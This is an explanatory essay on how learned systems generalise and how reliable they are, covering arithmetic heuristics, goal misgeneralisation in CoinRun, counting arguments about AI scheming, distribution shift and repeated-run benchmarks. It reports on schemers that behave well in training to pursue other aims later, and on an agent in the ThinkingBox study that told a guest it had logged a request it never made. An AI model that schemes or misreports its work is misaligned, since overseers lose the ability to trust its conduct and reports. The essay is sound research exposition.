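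Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91 percent of the important neurons to such patterns. When they switched off all the neurons of one type at a time, accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further because several types of neuron support each answer.

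For numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B was right on 97 percent of additions, 96 percent of subtractions, 92 percent of divisions and 84 percent of multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues tested their suspicion that it failed where too few heuristics applied. The problems it got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics, on average, than those it got right, but slightly less total support for the right answer. Some neurons failed to respond to problems that fitted their pattern, or raised the right answer's score too little.

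No mathematical identity guarantees that these contributions add up to the right answer for every pair of numbers. If the model gets 226 − 68 and 226 − 70 right, it will probably get 226 − 69 right, but a different set of neurons contributes to that answer, and their total may be too small. The model can therefore make isolated errors that are hard to predict. GPT-5.2's mistake on 127 × 82, which Sato found, looks like such an error, but Nikankin and colleagues studied much smaller models, and GPT-5.2 may work differently.

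Nikankin and colleagues defined the heuristics as patterns that people can recognise, but the multiplication case shows that describing a model in the wrong terms can hide a tidy procedure. An exact procedure is unlikely because 16 percent of multiplications went wrong, but an approximate one could be hidden among the heuristics. The models also process numbers such as 226 as single tokens, which rules out the digit-by-digit method that children learn. The researchers acknowledge that models that process digits separately might work differently.

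### A correct reward and the wrong behaviour

An agent can also learn an unintended rule when the reward is exactly right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

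Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new setting the agent keeps its skills but acts as though it had a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. Falling into the first pit would instead have been a failure of skill. Unlike in specification gaming, the reward was correct, since running past the coin earned nothing. But during training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same points, so the reward didn't favour either goal.

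Other games produced similar results. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because a rule based on colour and a rule based on shape both fit the training.

More varied training helped. When just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin far less often, and adding more of these levels improved it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent then coped with coins anywhere. The cheese experiment needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues had to scatter the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped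 relying on location.

### Does it matter how many wrong rules there are?

Some writers on AI risk argue that training will usually produce something other than what developers intended, because countless rules fit any set of examples and very few of them are the intended one. This is called a counting argument. One version, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and quoted in a comment under the essay discussed next, is that AI systems may pursue unintended goals "because there are many ways to perform well in training".

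Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They are responding to the claim that AI systems will probably become schemers, which behave well in training in order to pursue other aims later, but their main objection applies to counting arguments in general. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the examples is 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to almost all the other problems. A counting argument would therefore predict that the network fails on new problems, but such networks do generalise.

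Networks can represent functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded a network for failing on examples outside its training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but close to guessing on new data, where ordinary training reached 98.5 percent. These bad solutions were often close to the good one, but ordinary training avoided them. It is strongly biased toward some of the rules that fit, so the number of alternatives is a poor guide to which one it will find.

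Counting also gives different answers depending on what one counts. The post *counting arguments in ai safety*, from May 2026, uses a puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is a third if "random" means choosing two points on the edge, a half if it means choosing a point along a radius, and a quarter if it means choosing the chord's midpoint anywhere in the circle. The same problem arises with the shop's five decisions. Sixteen cut-offs fit them if one counts in days, which gives day 30 a one in sixteen chance. Someone who assumes that shops choose multiples of five finds only 30, 35 and 40, and gives day 30 a one in three chance.

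One commenter on the post objects that, under almost any reasonable way of counting, the desired outcome is still a tiny share of the possibilities. The post's author replies that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection repeatedly produces legs.

Defenders of counting can give a better reply by counting settings of the network instead of functions. Steven Byrnes makes a version of this reply in a comment under Belrose and Pope's essay. Suppose a network stores 1,000 binary digits. If a table of memorised answers takes up 900 of them, the other 100 can have any values, so 2¹⁰⁰ settings contain that table. If a short general rule takes up 100, then 2⁹⁰⁰ settings contain the rule. Because simple rules occur in far more settings than complicated ones, mere memorisation is no longer the expected result. The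 expected result is now the simplest rule that fits the examples, which may not be the intended one. Byrnes also argues that a system capable of scheming could do well in training with almost any goal, though he adds that the CoinRun agents are far from capable of scheming.

Modular addition is strong evidence against the simple version of the argument. The number of ways to fill in the untrained pairs with wrong answers has more than 18,000 digits, yet the network found the right rule. In Davis's dialogue, the optimist relies on this case, and the pessimist replies that modular addition has one neat solution while messier tasks do not. Nikankin and colleagues' results partly support the pessimist. Llama3-8B got most additions right, which counting the possible functions would not predict, but it learned a combination of partial rules that gets 3 percent of them wrong. There can be very many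 nearly right rules, and a preference for simplicity may not be strong enough to pick out the exact one.

CoinRun is a harder case for Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want". Training there was strongly biased toward running right. The optimist in the dialogue says that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the levels is enough to correct this, which slightly overstates what Langosco and colleagues found. The pessimist asks whether anyone could have identified the failure in advance. That objection matters for the shop, which can add refunds for expensive items to its examples only if it suspects that the assistant has learned to go by price.

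What a system learns therefore depends less on the number of rival rules than on which rules the training procedure favours and whether any example separates those from the intended one. The shop can look for undecided cases by training several assistants with different seeds and comparing their decisions on the same new requests. Where they disagree, the examples do not determine the rule, and a manager can decide those cases and add them to the training set. Agreement is less informative, because all the assistants may have learned the same unintended rule. Langosco and colleagues also trained their agents with several seeds, and the agents consistently ran past the coin.

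## What happens when the inputs change?

A held-out score applies only to the mix of inputs used in training. In use, a system soon receives a different mix, because customers, cameras and company policies change. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs in use and those in training, and its consequences depend on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a customer's message, and y the correct output for it. The probability of meeting a particular pair can be split in two ways:

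P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose the shop starts selling to Spain and a fifth of its messages now arrive in Spanish. The rule still holds, since a sealed item returned on day 12 gets a refund in either language, but the assistant may read Spanish badly. The holiday sale that multiplied day-30 returns was also a covariate shift.

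Label shift changes the proportion of each kind of case, P(y), but not the way customers with each kind of case write, P(x | y). Suppose refundable requests fall from 80 to 50 percent of the total, and that a tenth of refundable requests and a fifth of the others don't mention the seal. Before the shift, 8 percent of all requests were refundable and didn't mention the seal, and 4 percent were non-refundable and didn't mention it, so "refund" was the better guess for these messages. After the shift, the figures are 5 and 10 percent, so "decline" is the better guess. The best guess changes only because these messages leave out a fact that settles the case. An assistant that looks up the date and asks about the seal can keep applying the same rule.

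In concept shift, P(y | x) changes even when the input contains every relevant fact. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, a sealed item returned on day 20 no longer qualifies for a refund. Only this kind of shift makes the old rule wrong. An assistant that learned that rule perfectly will wrongly refund every sealed item returned from day 15 to day 30. The old held-out test can't reveal these errors because its labels also follow the old rule. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads an outdated policy document and approves a refund that current rules prohibit.

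### New photographs and new hospitals

Accuracy can fall a lot even when researchers try to keep new inputs similar to the old ones. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that served for years as the standard test of image classifiers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a second test set, ImageNetV2, built by repeating the original procedure. The researchers took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The model that scored best on the old test dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent.

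Chance could explain about one point of the drop in accuracy. The newest models tended to lose slightly less than older ones. If developers had gradually fitted their models to the old test, the newest should have lost the most, because they had been tuned the most. Across all the models, accuracy on the new test was about 1.11 times accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

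Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained how that happened in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets on the share of workers who agreed that a photograph fitted its label, but they had asked only about ten workers per photograph. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The selected coins seem always to land heads, but they will not keep doing so. In the same way, some unclear photographs got in through lucky scores. With 40 workers per photograph, average agreement was 85.2 percent for the old set and 80.7 percent for the new one. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy unexplained. The models were less fragile than the first result suggested, but a sampling bias that careful researchers had missed still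 lowered their accuracy by about 8 points.

Accuracy can fall further when a model is used at a new hospital. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in real use. In one of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, the task is to identify whether an image of tissue from a breast cancer patient shows a tumour. The test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data and that stains and photographs tissue differently. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on this dataset for *Accuracy on the Line*. Among the models that were 95 percent accurate at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 percent (no better than guessing) to 95 percent.

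Hospitals have had the same problem with software already in use. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that validations outside the company produced values from 0.47 to 0.83. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so how well the orders predict sepsis depends on local prescribing habits.

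Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. Each site had tuned the new version on its own past patients, which may account for part of the improvement. The alert threshold needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases still differed between sites. It was 14 out of 100 at a hospital in Michigan and 37 at the Emory hospitals in Georgia.

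The share of patients with sepsis also varied, which affects how far staff can trust an alert. In the Oregon system, 6.4 percent of the visits analysed involved sepsis. The model flagged 60 percent of these and 12 percent of the rest. That is 38 correct alerts and 112 false ones per 1,000 visits, so about one alert in four was correct. At MetroHealth in Ohio, the sepsis rate was 1.8 percent. With Oregon's detection and false-alarm rates, only one alert in twelve would have been correct there. But the model raised false alarms on just 4 percent of MetroHealth's other patients, so a fifth of its alerts were correct. Neither hospital could have predicted its own share of correct alerts from the other's results, and Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model locally.

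### Can accuracy before a shift predict accuracy after it?

Accuracy before and after a shift is often closely related, as it was on the two ImageNet tests. Miller and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models on a range of shifts, and on many of them a model's accuracy before the shift almost determined its accuracy afterwards. They measured how closely the models' scores followed a line using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. It was 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.984 for satellite images from later years, and 0.881 for wildlife photographs from new cameras. Longer training, different settings or more data of the same kind moved a model along the same line. A developer who improves the ordinary test score can therefore expect better results after such a shift, though usually still worse than before it.

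The line is straight only after a change of scale. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Miller and colleagues plot Φ⁻¹ of each accuracy, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. They also prove that a simple model of shift produces such a line. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread of the clouds by γ, and adds a push in a random direction. For a classifier with a flat boundary,

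Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

If α/γ is 0.7, accuracy drops from 84.1 to 75.8 percent for one classifier and from 97.7 to 91.9 percent for another. The random push has little effect when d is large, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to the one direction the classifier relies on.

The relation can fail completely, as it does on Camelyon17-WILDS. It can also hold on average but fail for most individual cases, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They took 1,800 models trained on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth, from a different source. Over all 71,433 new images, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar and new X-rays was 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 new images (77 percent), it was −0.60, so models that did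 better on the familiar X-rays tended to do worse on these.

Both results can be true because the remaining images can dominate the average. If a better model loses 2 points on three quarters of the images and gains 20 points on the rest, it gains 3.5 points overall. Salaudeen and colleagues searched for a subset with a negative correlation, and such a search could have found one by luck, so they measured the correlation on models not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and almost disappeared in subsets of the most frequently misclassified images. The subset with a negative correlation varied widely in size, and on a benchmark of drawings and photographs it was only 6 percent of the new images.

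Shortcuts may explain why models that do better on ordinary tests often do better on changed inputs too. Relying on grass to recognise cows, for example, also helps on new photographs if those cows stand on grass. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks show this pattern because they leave out the shifts that make shortcuts harmful. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, add that noisy training data and irrelevant features can together be enough to reverse it. When it reverses, choosing the model with the best ordinary test score means missing the best one for the new conditions, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) point out in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. The pattern is therefore useful for comparing models on a shift that someone has already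 measured, but it is weak evidence about unmeasured shifts.

### What larger training sets changed

Some models are more accurate after a shift than the line predicts. Researchers call the extra accuracy effective robustness. A well-known example is CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model trained to match images with captions from the internet. It performed unusually well on sketches, paintings and other images that differ from ordinary photographs.

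At first it was unclear whether CLIP's robustness came from the language in the captions or the variety of the images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested the possible causes separately and attributed it almost entirely to the more diverse training data. Language supervision alone did not produce it. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) then tested whether the robustness came from similar pictures in the training data. A classifier separated natural images from drawings and other renditions in a large web collection, and a version of CLIP was trained only on natural images, 57 million of them. This version did much worse on renditions.

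CLIP's varied training data made many otherwise unfamiliar inputs familiar, but did not give it a general ability to handle inputs unlike those it had seen. The same may be true of language models, whose training data are larger still. A shop that adopts one can expect it to read Spanish, because the web contains a lot of Spanish. But if the shop changes its return period, it has to give the model the new one, which is not on any web page from before the change. Pre-training also doesn't always help beyond raising accuracy both before and after a shift. Miller and colleagues found that models pre-trained on ImageNet and then tuned on satellite images scored higher on both, but their scores fell on the same line as those of models without pre-training.

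### Rewording a request

For a refund assistant, the smallest change in input is another customer asking for the same thing in different words. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured how well language models handle such variation. They built their test, IFEval++, from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They generated nine related prompts for each original, giving 541 cases of ten prompts each.

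Three of the nine variants reword the original prompt. Three add a compatible requirement, such as separating paragraphs with a blank line. The last three slightly change the requirement or the task, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model passes a case only if it satisfies the original requirements, or the changed ones where they differ, on the original and all nine variants. Running one prompt ten times would instead measure consistency under repetition.

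OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.9 percent on the original prompts but passed 78.4 percent of the ten-prompt cases, a relative fall of 18.3 percent and the smallest among the 46 models. The very small model Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative fall, 61.8 percent, from 58.0 to 22.2 percent. The ranking also changed, with Google's Gemma-3-27B rising from 17th among the open models on the original test to 7th on the new one.

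These falls come only partly from sensitivity to wording. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9 percent chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten in only 66 percent of cases. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated in certain cases. Rewording also had the smallest effect of the three variations. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4 percent of cases, compared with 88.7 percent for changed requirements and 86.5 percent for added ones.

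In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts that ask for a certain length and varied only the length requirement. They used word counts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, each preceded by "at least", "at most" or "around", and ran the resulting 10,944 prompts on the small model Qwen3-8B. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail, although any answer that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second. Performance was especially erratic with "around". A developer who had tested only a few round numbers would have had little idea how the model would do on the others.

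*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) finds that spelling errors often lower language models' scores more than paraphrasing does. The researchers altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers, and recorded the worst result for each kind of change. Typing errors and similar damage to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while paraphrases lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points to damaged words and 5.7 to paraphrases. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. Real customers' rewordings could therefore lower scores by more than these figures imply.

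*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) automatically altered the IFEval prompts to resemble English written by second-language speakers. GPT-5.2's score fell from 78.4 to 64.3 percent. Heavy typing errors reduced it to 52.9 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost less than a point on the second-language prompts but 19 points with the typing errors. The synthetic errors may be cruder than the ones real writers make, but a shop that tests its assistant only on standard English could miss a drop in performance that mainly affects certain customers, such as second-language speakers.

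The harm a misreading does also depends on what the system can do next. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions in two tests of AI agents. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but several lost a lot on GAIA, which asks open-ended research questions. The researchers' explanation is that τ-bench allows few valid actions, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead to an entirely different web search, and later steps build on the mistake. This is encouraging for a refund desk with only two possible decisions.

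### Missing and misleading information

Agents also depend on inputs that the user never sees, such as policy documents, notes from earlier conversations and descriptions of software tools. In each altered task, Xu and colleagues changed either the user's request or one of these three inputs by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or inserting something false. The task's goal and correct result stayed the same, and the agent could get any missing information by asking.

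Ten recent models were tested on 25 tasks from each of two tests, with 12 altered versions of every task. On the altered versions, scores fell by an average of 21.8 percent in relative terms on APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, and by 26.4 percent on Toolathlon, which involves long sequences of actions in ordinary software. GPT-5.6-Sol went from 85.5 to 80.6 on APEX-Agents and Claude Opus 5 from 81.0 to 68.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the unaltered tasks, 88.0, but dropped to 47.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3. With 25 tasks per test, small differences between models mean little, but the difference between the two DeepSeek models' drops is large. More capable models tended to lose less, though the trend was not statistically significant.

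On Toolathlon, leaving details out of the user's request hurt performance far more than any other change. The refund assistant faces the same problem when a customer doesn't say whether the item is still sealed. It should ask, because an agent that guesses will sometimes pay refunds it shouldn't. Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. The model rarely questioned the altered information and often carried the error into later steps. False tool descriptions particularly hurt another model, Hunyuan-3-High. The tools still ran without an error message, so the agent got no sign that it had misunderstood them.

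### Changes chosen by an adversary

These tests use changes that were not chosen to defeat the system being tested. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a system give a wrong output. In Miller and colleagues' theory, a random change to an input barely affects a classifier with a flat boundary, but an adversary who knows the classifier can move the input directly towards the boundary. In 10,000 dimensions, that moves it about 100 times as far towards the boundary as a typical random change of the same size. Average-case robustness is accuracy over a typical mix of changes, while worst-case robustness requires the right output under every allowed change. If a refund assistant handles 999 of 1,000 wordings correctly, honest customers will seldom use the one it gets wrong, but a fraudster who finds it can use it every time. Models with similar ordinary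 accuracy can differ widely in the worst case, depending partly on whether developers used adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the output.

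## How consistently do current systems repeat a correct result?

A learned system can be unreliable even when the input doesn't change. If a shop tests its refund assistant once on a day-30 return and sees the right decision, it knows that the assistant can get that case right, but not how often it will. Researchers measure this by running each task several times and counting the successes.

### Right at least once and right every time

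Let p be the probability that a system completes a particular task correctly on one attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k attempts succeed is

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. With a single attempt, both equal p, the probability that any one attempt succeeds. With more independent attempts, pass@k rises towards 1 and pass^k falls towards 0, unless p is exactly 0 or 1. If p is 0.9, four attempts give a pass@4 of 99.99 percent and a pass^4 of about 66 percent.

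Which of the two matters depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can let a model try 100 times and keep whatever passes. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the model finds a proof 99.4 percent of the time, and the failed attempts use only computing time. The refund desk has no such program, so the customer gets the assistant's first decision. A system can therefore be very useful for finding proofs but too inconsistent to decide refunds.

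Because each task in a test has its own p, researchers calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose one assistant has a 90 percent chance of success on every kind of request, while another always succeeds on nine kinds in ten and always fails on the tenth. Both score 90 percent on single attempts. On pass^4, the first scores 66 percent and the second still scores 90, because the second assistant gets the same result every time it repeats a task.

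These two assistants are the extreme cases. If the average success rate is a, pass^k lies between a^k and a. It equals a^k when all tasks are equally hard, and a when every task either always succeeds or always fails. (If p is the success rate on a single task, the curve p^k bends upwards, so the average of p^k is at least a^k.) Comparing a measured score with these limits shows whether a system's failures are scattered over all the tasks or concentrated in some of them.

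*KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant, built on Claude Opus 4.6, that attempted 89 tasks from Terminal Bench 2.0 five times each and succeeded on 277 of the 445 attempts (62.2 percent). It succeeded all five times on 39 tasks (44 percent) and at least once on 70 (79 percent). If the odds of success had been the same on every task, those shares would have been about 9 percent and 99 percent. The assistant failed 19 tasks every time. On the other 31, roughly a third of the tasks, the result depended on the run, and it succeeded in about half of its attempts.

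Raising a system's observed success rate to the power k tends to overestimate pass^k when there are only a few runs. If a system succeeds in five runs out of six, this method gives a pass^4 of 48 percent. An estimate that is right on average is the share of all possible sets of four runs that contain no failure. Here that is five sets out of 15, or 33 percent. Yao and colleagues used this second method when they introduced pass^k in 2024 with the customer-service test τ-bench.

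### Different answers at temperature zero

Language models often produce different text from the same prompt even at a sampling temperature of zero, where they always pick the token with the highest score and so should produce the same text every time. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab identified the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model computes each token's score from a huge number of such sums, with more digits but the same kind of error.

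A computer that adds numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors each time, so rounding alone would not make the results vary. The order changes because a provider's server processes requests from many customers together in batches, and the software splits up long sums differently for large and small batches. The shop's message may share a batch with three others at night and with fifty in the afternoon, so its scores can differ slightly even though the message is the same. The customer cannot see or control this.

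The difference is usually far too small to matter, but it can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal scores. The model then adds a different token to the text and computes every later token from the changed text.

Horace He and colleagues asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The researchers then rewrote the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. With this change, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers.

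Both birthplaces are correct, so this experiment measured variation in wording, not correctness. For a refund assistant, such variation matters mainly when "refund" and "decline" have nearly the same score. If the assistant was right on 60 percent of runs for some message, a repeatable version will be either always right or always wrong on that exact message. Repeatability can therefore raise pass^k, but it can also lower pass@k. If a customer adds a comma, the assistant receives a different message and may give a different result.

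Many current models also don't let users set the temperature to zero. In their study of agents, discussed below, Rabanser and colleagues had to use the providers' default settings for models that reason at length before answering. An agent's surroundings can also vary. For example, a web search may return different pages on different days.

### Easy questions, asked many times

Until recently, most tests of language models became harder as the models improved, and usually required only a single success. In November 2026, Google DeepMind took the opposite approach with *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which describes 544 elementary prompts, some with pictures, that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour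 of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic. The exam therefore combines repetition with the kind of variation that IFEval++ uses. The best five of the 18 models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts, but they averaged 85.8 percent on the main measure, family pass^4.

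In Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, a model answers each prompt in a family of four prompts four times, and passes the family only if all 16 answers are right (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8 percent on single attempts and 92.4 percent on families. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have passed only about 70 percent of families (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70), so its mistakes were concentrated in a small number of them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5 percent of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 percent, and the weakest model passed 18.6 percent.

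Hardly any of these failures came from a complete lack of ability. The top five models all reached 100 percent on family pass@4, which gives credit for succeeding at least once. Even the weakest model came close to that, but its two scores differed by 80 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for Astra. With 136 families, each score has a margin of error of several points (about 4 or 5 for Astra), so small differences in rank mean little.

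Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had already answered incorrectly, so the exam does not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. Scores would be higher on a random sample of equally simple questions, because it would include many that no current model ever gets wrong. The selection used models from the spring of 2026, but newer models still got some of the questions wrong months later, so the difficulty was not specific to one model.

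Errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 percent of cases and miscounted objects in 23 percent. Perception errors were this common partly because 316 of the 544 prompts contain pictures (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Allowing for that, a prompt with a picture was still at least twice as likely to get a wrong answer as one without. Kelly and colleagues also found that letting a model reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A refund assistant that reads typed messages is less likely to make a mistake than one that has to judge from a photograph whether a seal is broken.

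The questions are easy for people, but people don't get them all right either. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' score. Estimating how people would do on the family measure would require repeated attempts by the same people.

### Agents over repeated runs

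An agent can vary in more ways than a model that answers one question, because it chooses which tools to use and in what order. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on their four dimensions of reliability. They used 165 research tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 other airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

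Their score for consistent outcomes starts from p(1 − p), the variance of a result that is either success or failure. It is greatest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds at a task half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores 0.64. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, because the score is designed to measure consistency regardless of correctness. With only five runs, agents look more consistent than they are. If the true success rate on a task is 90 percent, scores from sets of five runs average 0.71 instead of 0.64, because many of those sets contain no failures.

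Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both tests. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order. The amount of text they generated and the computing they used also varied widely for the same task, which makes costs hard to predict. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their attempts can vary more.

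Calibration did improve noticeably in recent models, but good calibration isn't enough to identify which decisions to check. An assistant that is right on 90 percent of requests and reports 90 percent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence scores can't be used to find its mistakes. That requires discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to successes than to failures, and researchers measure it with AUROC. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the most recent models.

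Recent models also broke fewer rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity before changing a booking. The most common remaining violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most agents also performed well when the researchers made tools fail or return errors a fifth of the time.

The combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the website that accompanies the study, reports that the same agent can have quite different profiles on the two tests, so a good result on one does little to predict the result on the other.

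The evidence has limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues point out. Two tests are a narrow sample of what agents do, and 26 tasks is a small number. Each test used one set of surrounding software, and results might differ with other software. A language model judged the rule violations, and it can make mistakes. The researchers used their own judgment in choosing the metrics and weighting them equally. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which probably made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The study does not include the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

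More runs show more clearly how an agent's failures are distributed. Thinkingbox, a test of business tasks such as retail orders and hotel bookings, runs each task 20 times. It checks the records an agent leaves behind rather than what the agent reports. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an agent that would seem successful to anyone reading only the conversation. The agent tells a guest it has added a request for a quiet room, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

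*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper on Thinkingbox, reports that Claude Opus 5 has the highest average score, 66.5 percent, about a point ahead of GPT-5.4. Opus 5's score falls to 47.5 percent on pass^20, which counts only tasks completed in all 20 attempts. If the model had had the same 66.5 percent chance on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only about 0.03 percent of them. Its successes are therefore concentrated on tasks it nearly always completes. On the rest, a little over half of the total, it succeeded in roughly 36 percent of attempts.

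The fall is less of a problem for businesses than it suggests, because a company could run each of its tasks 20 times, give the system the ones it always completes correctly, and keep the others for its staff. It would need to test each area of work separately, because Opus 5's average ranged from 50 to 81 percent across the five areas tested.

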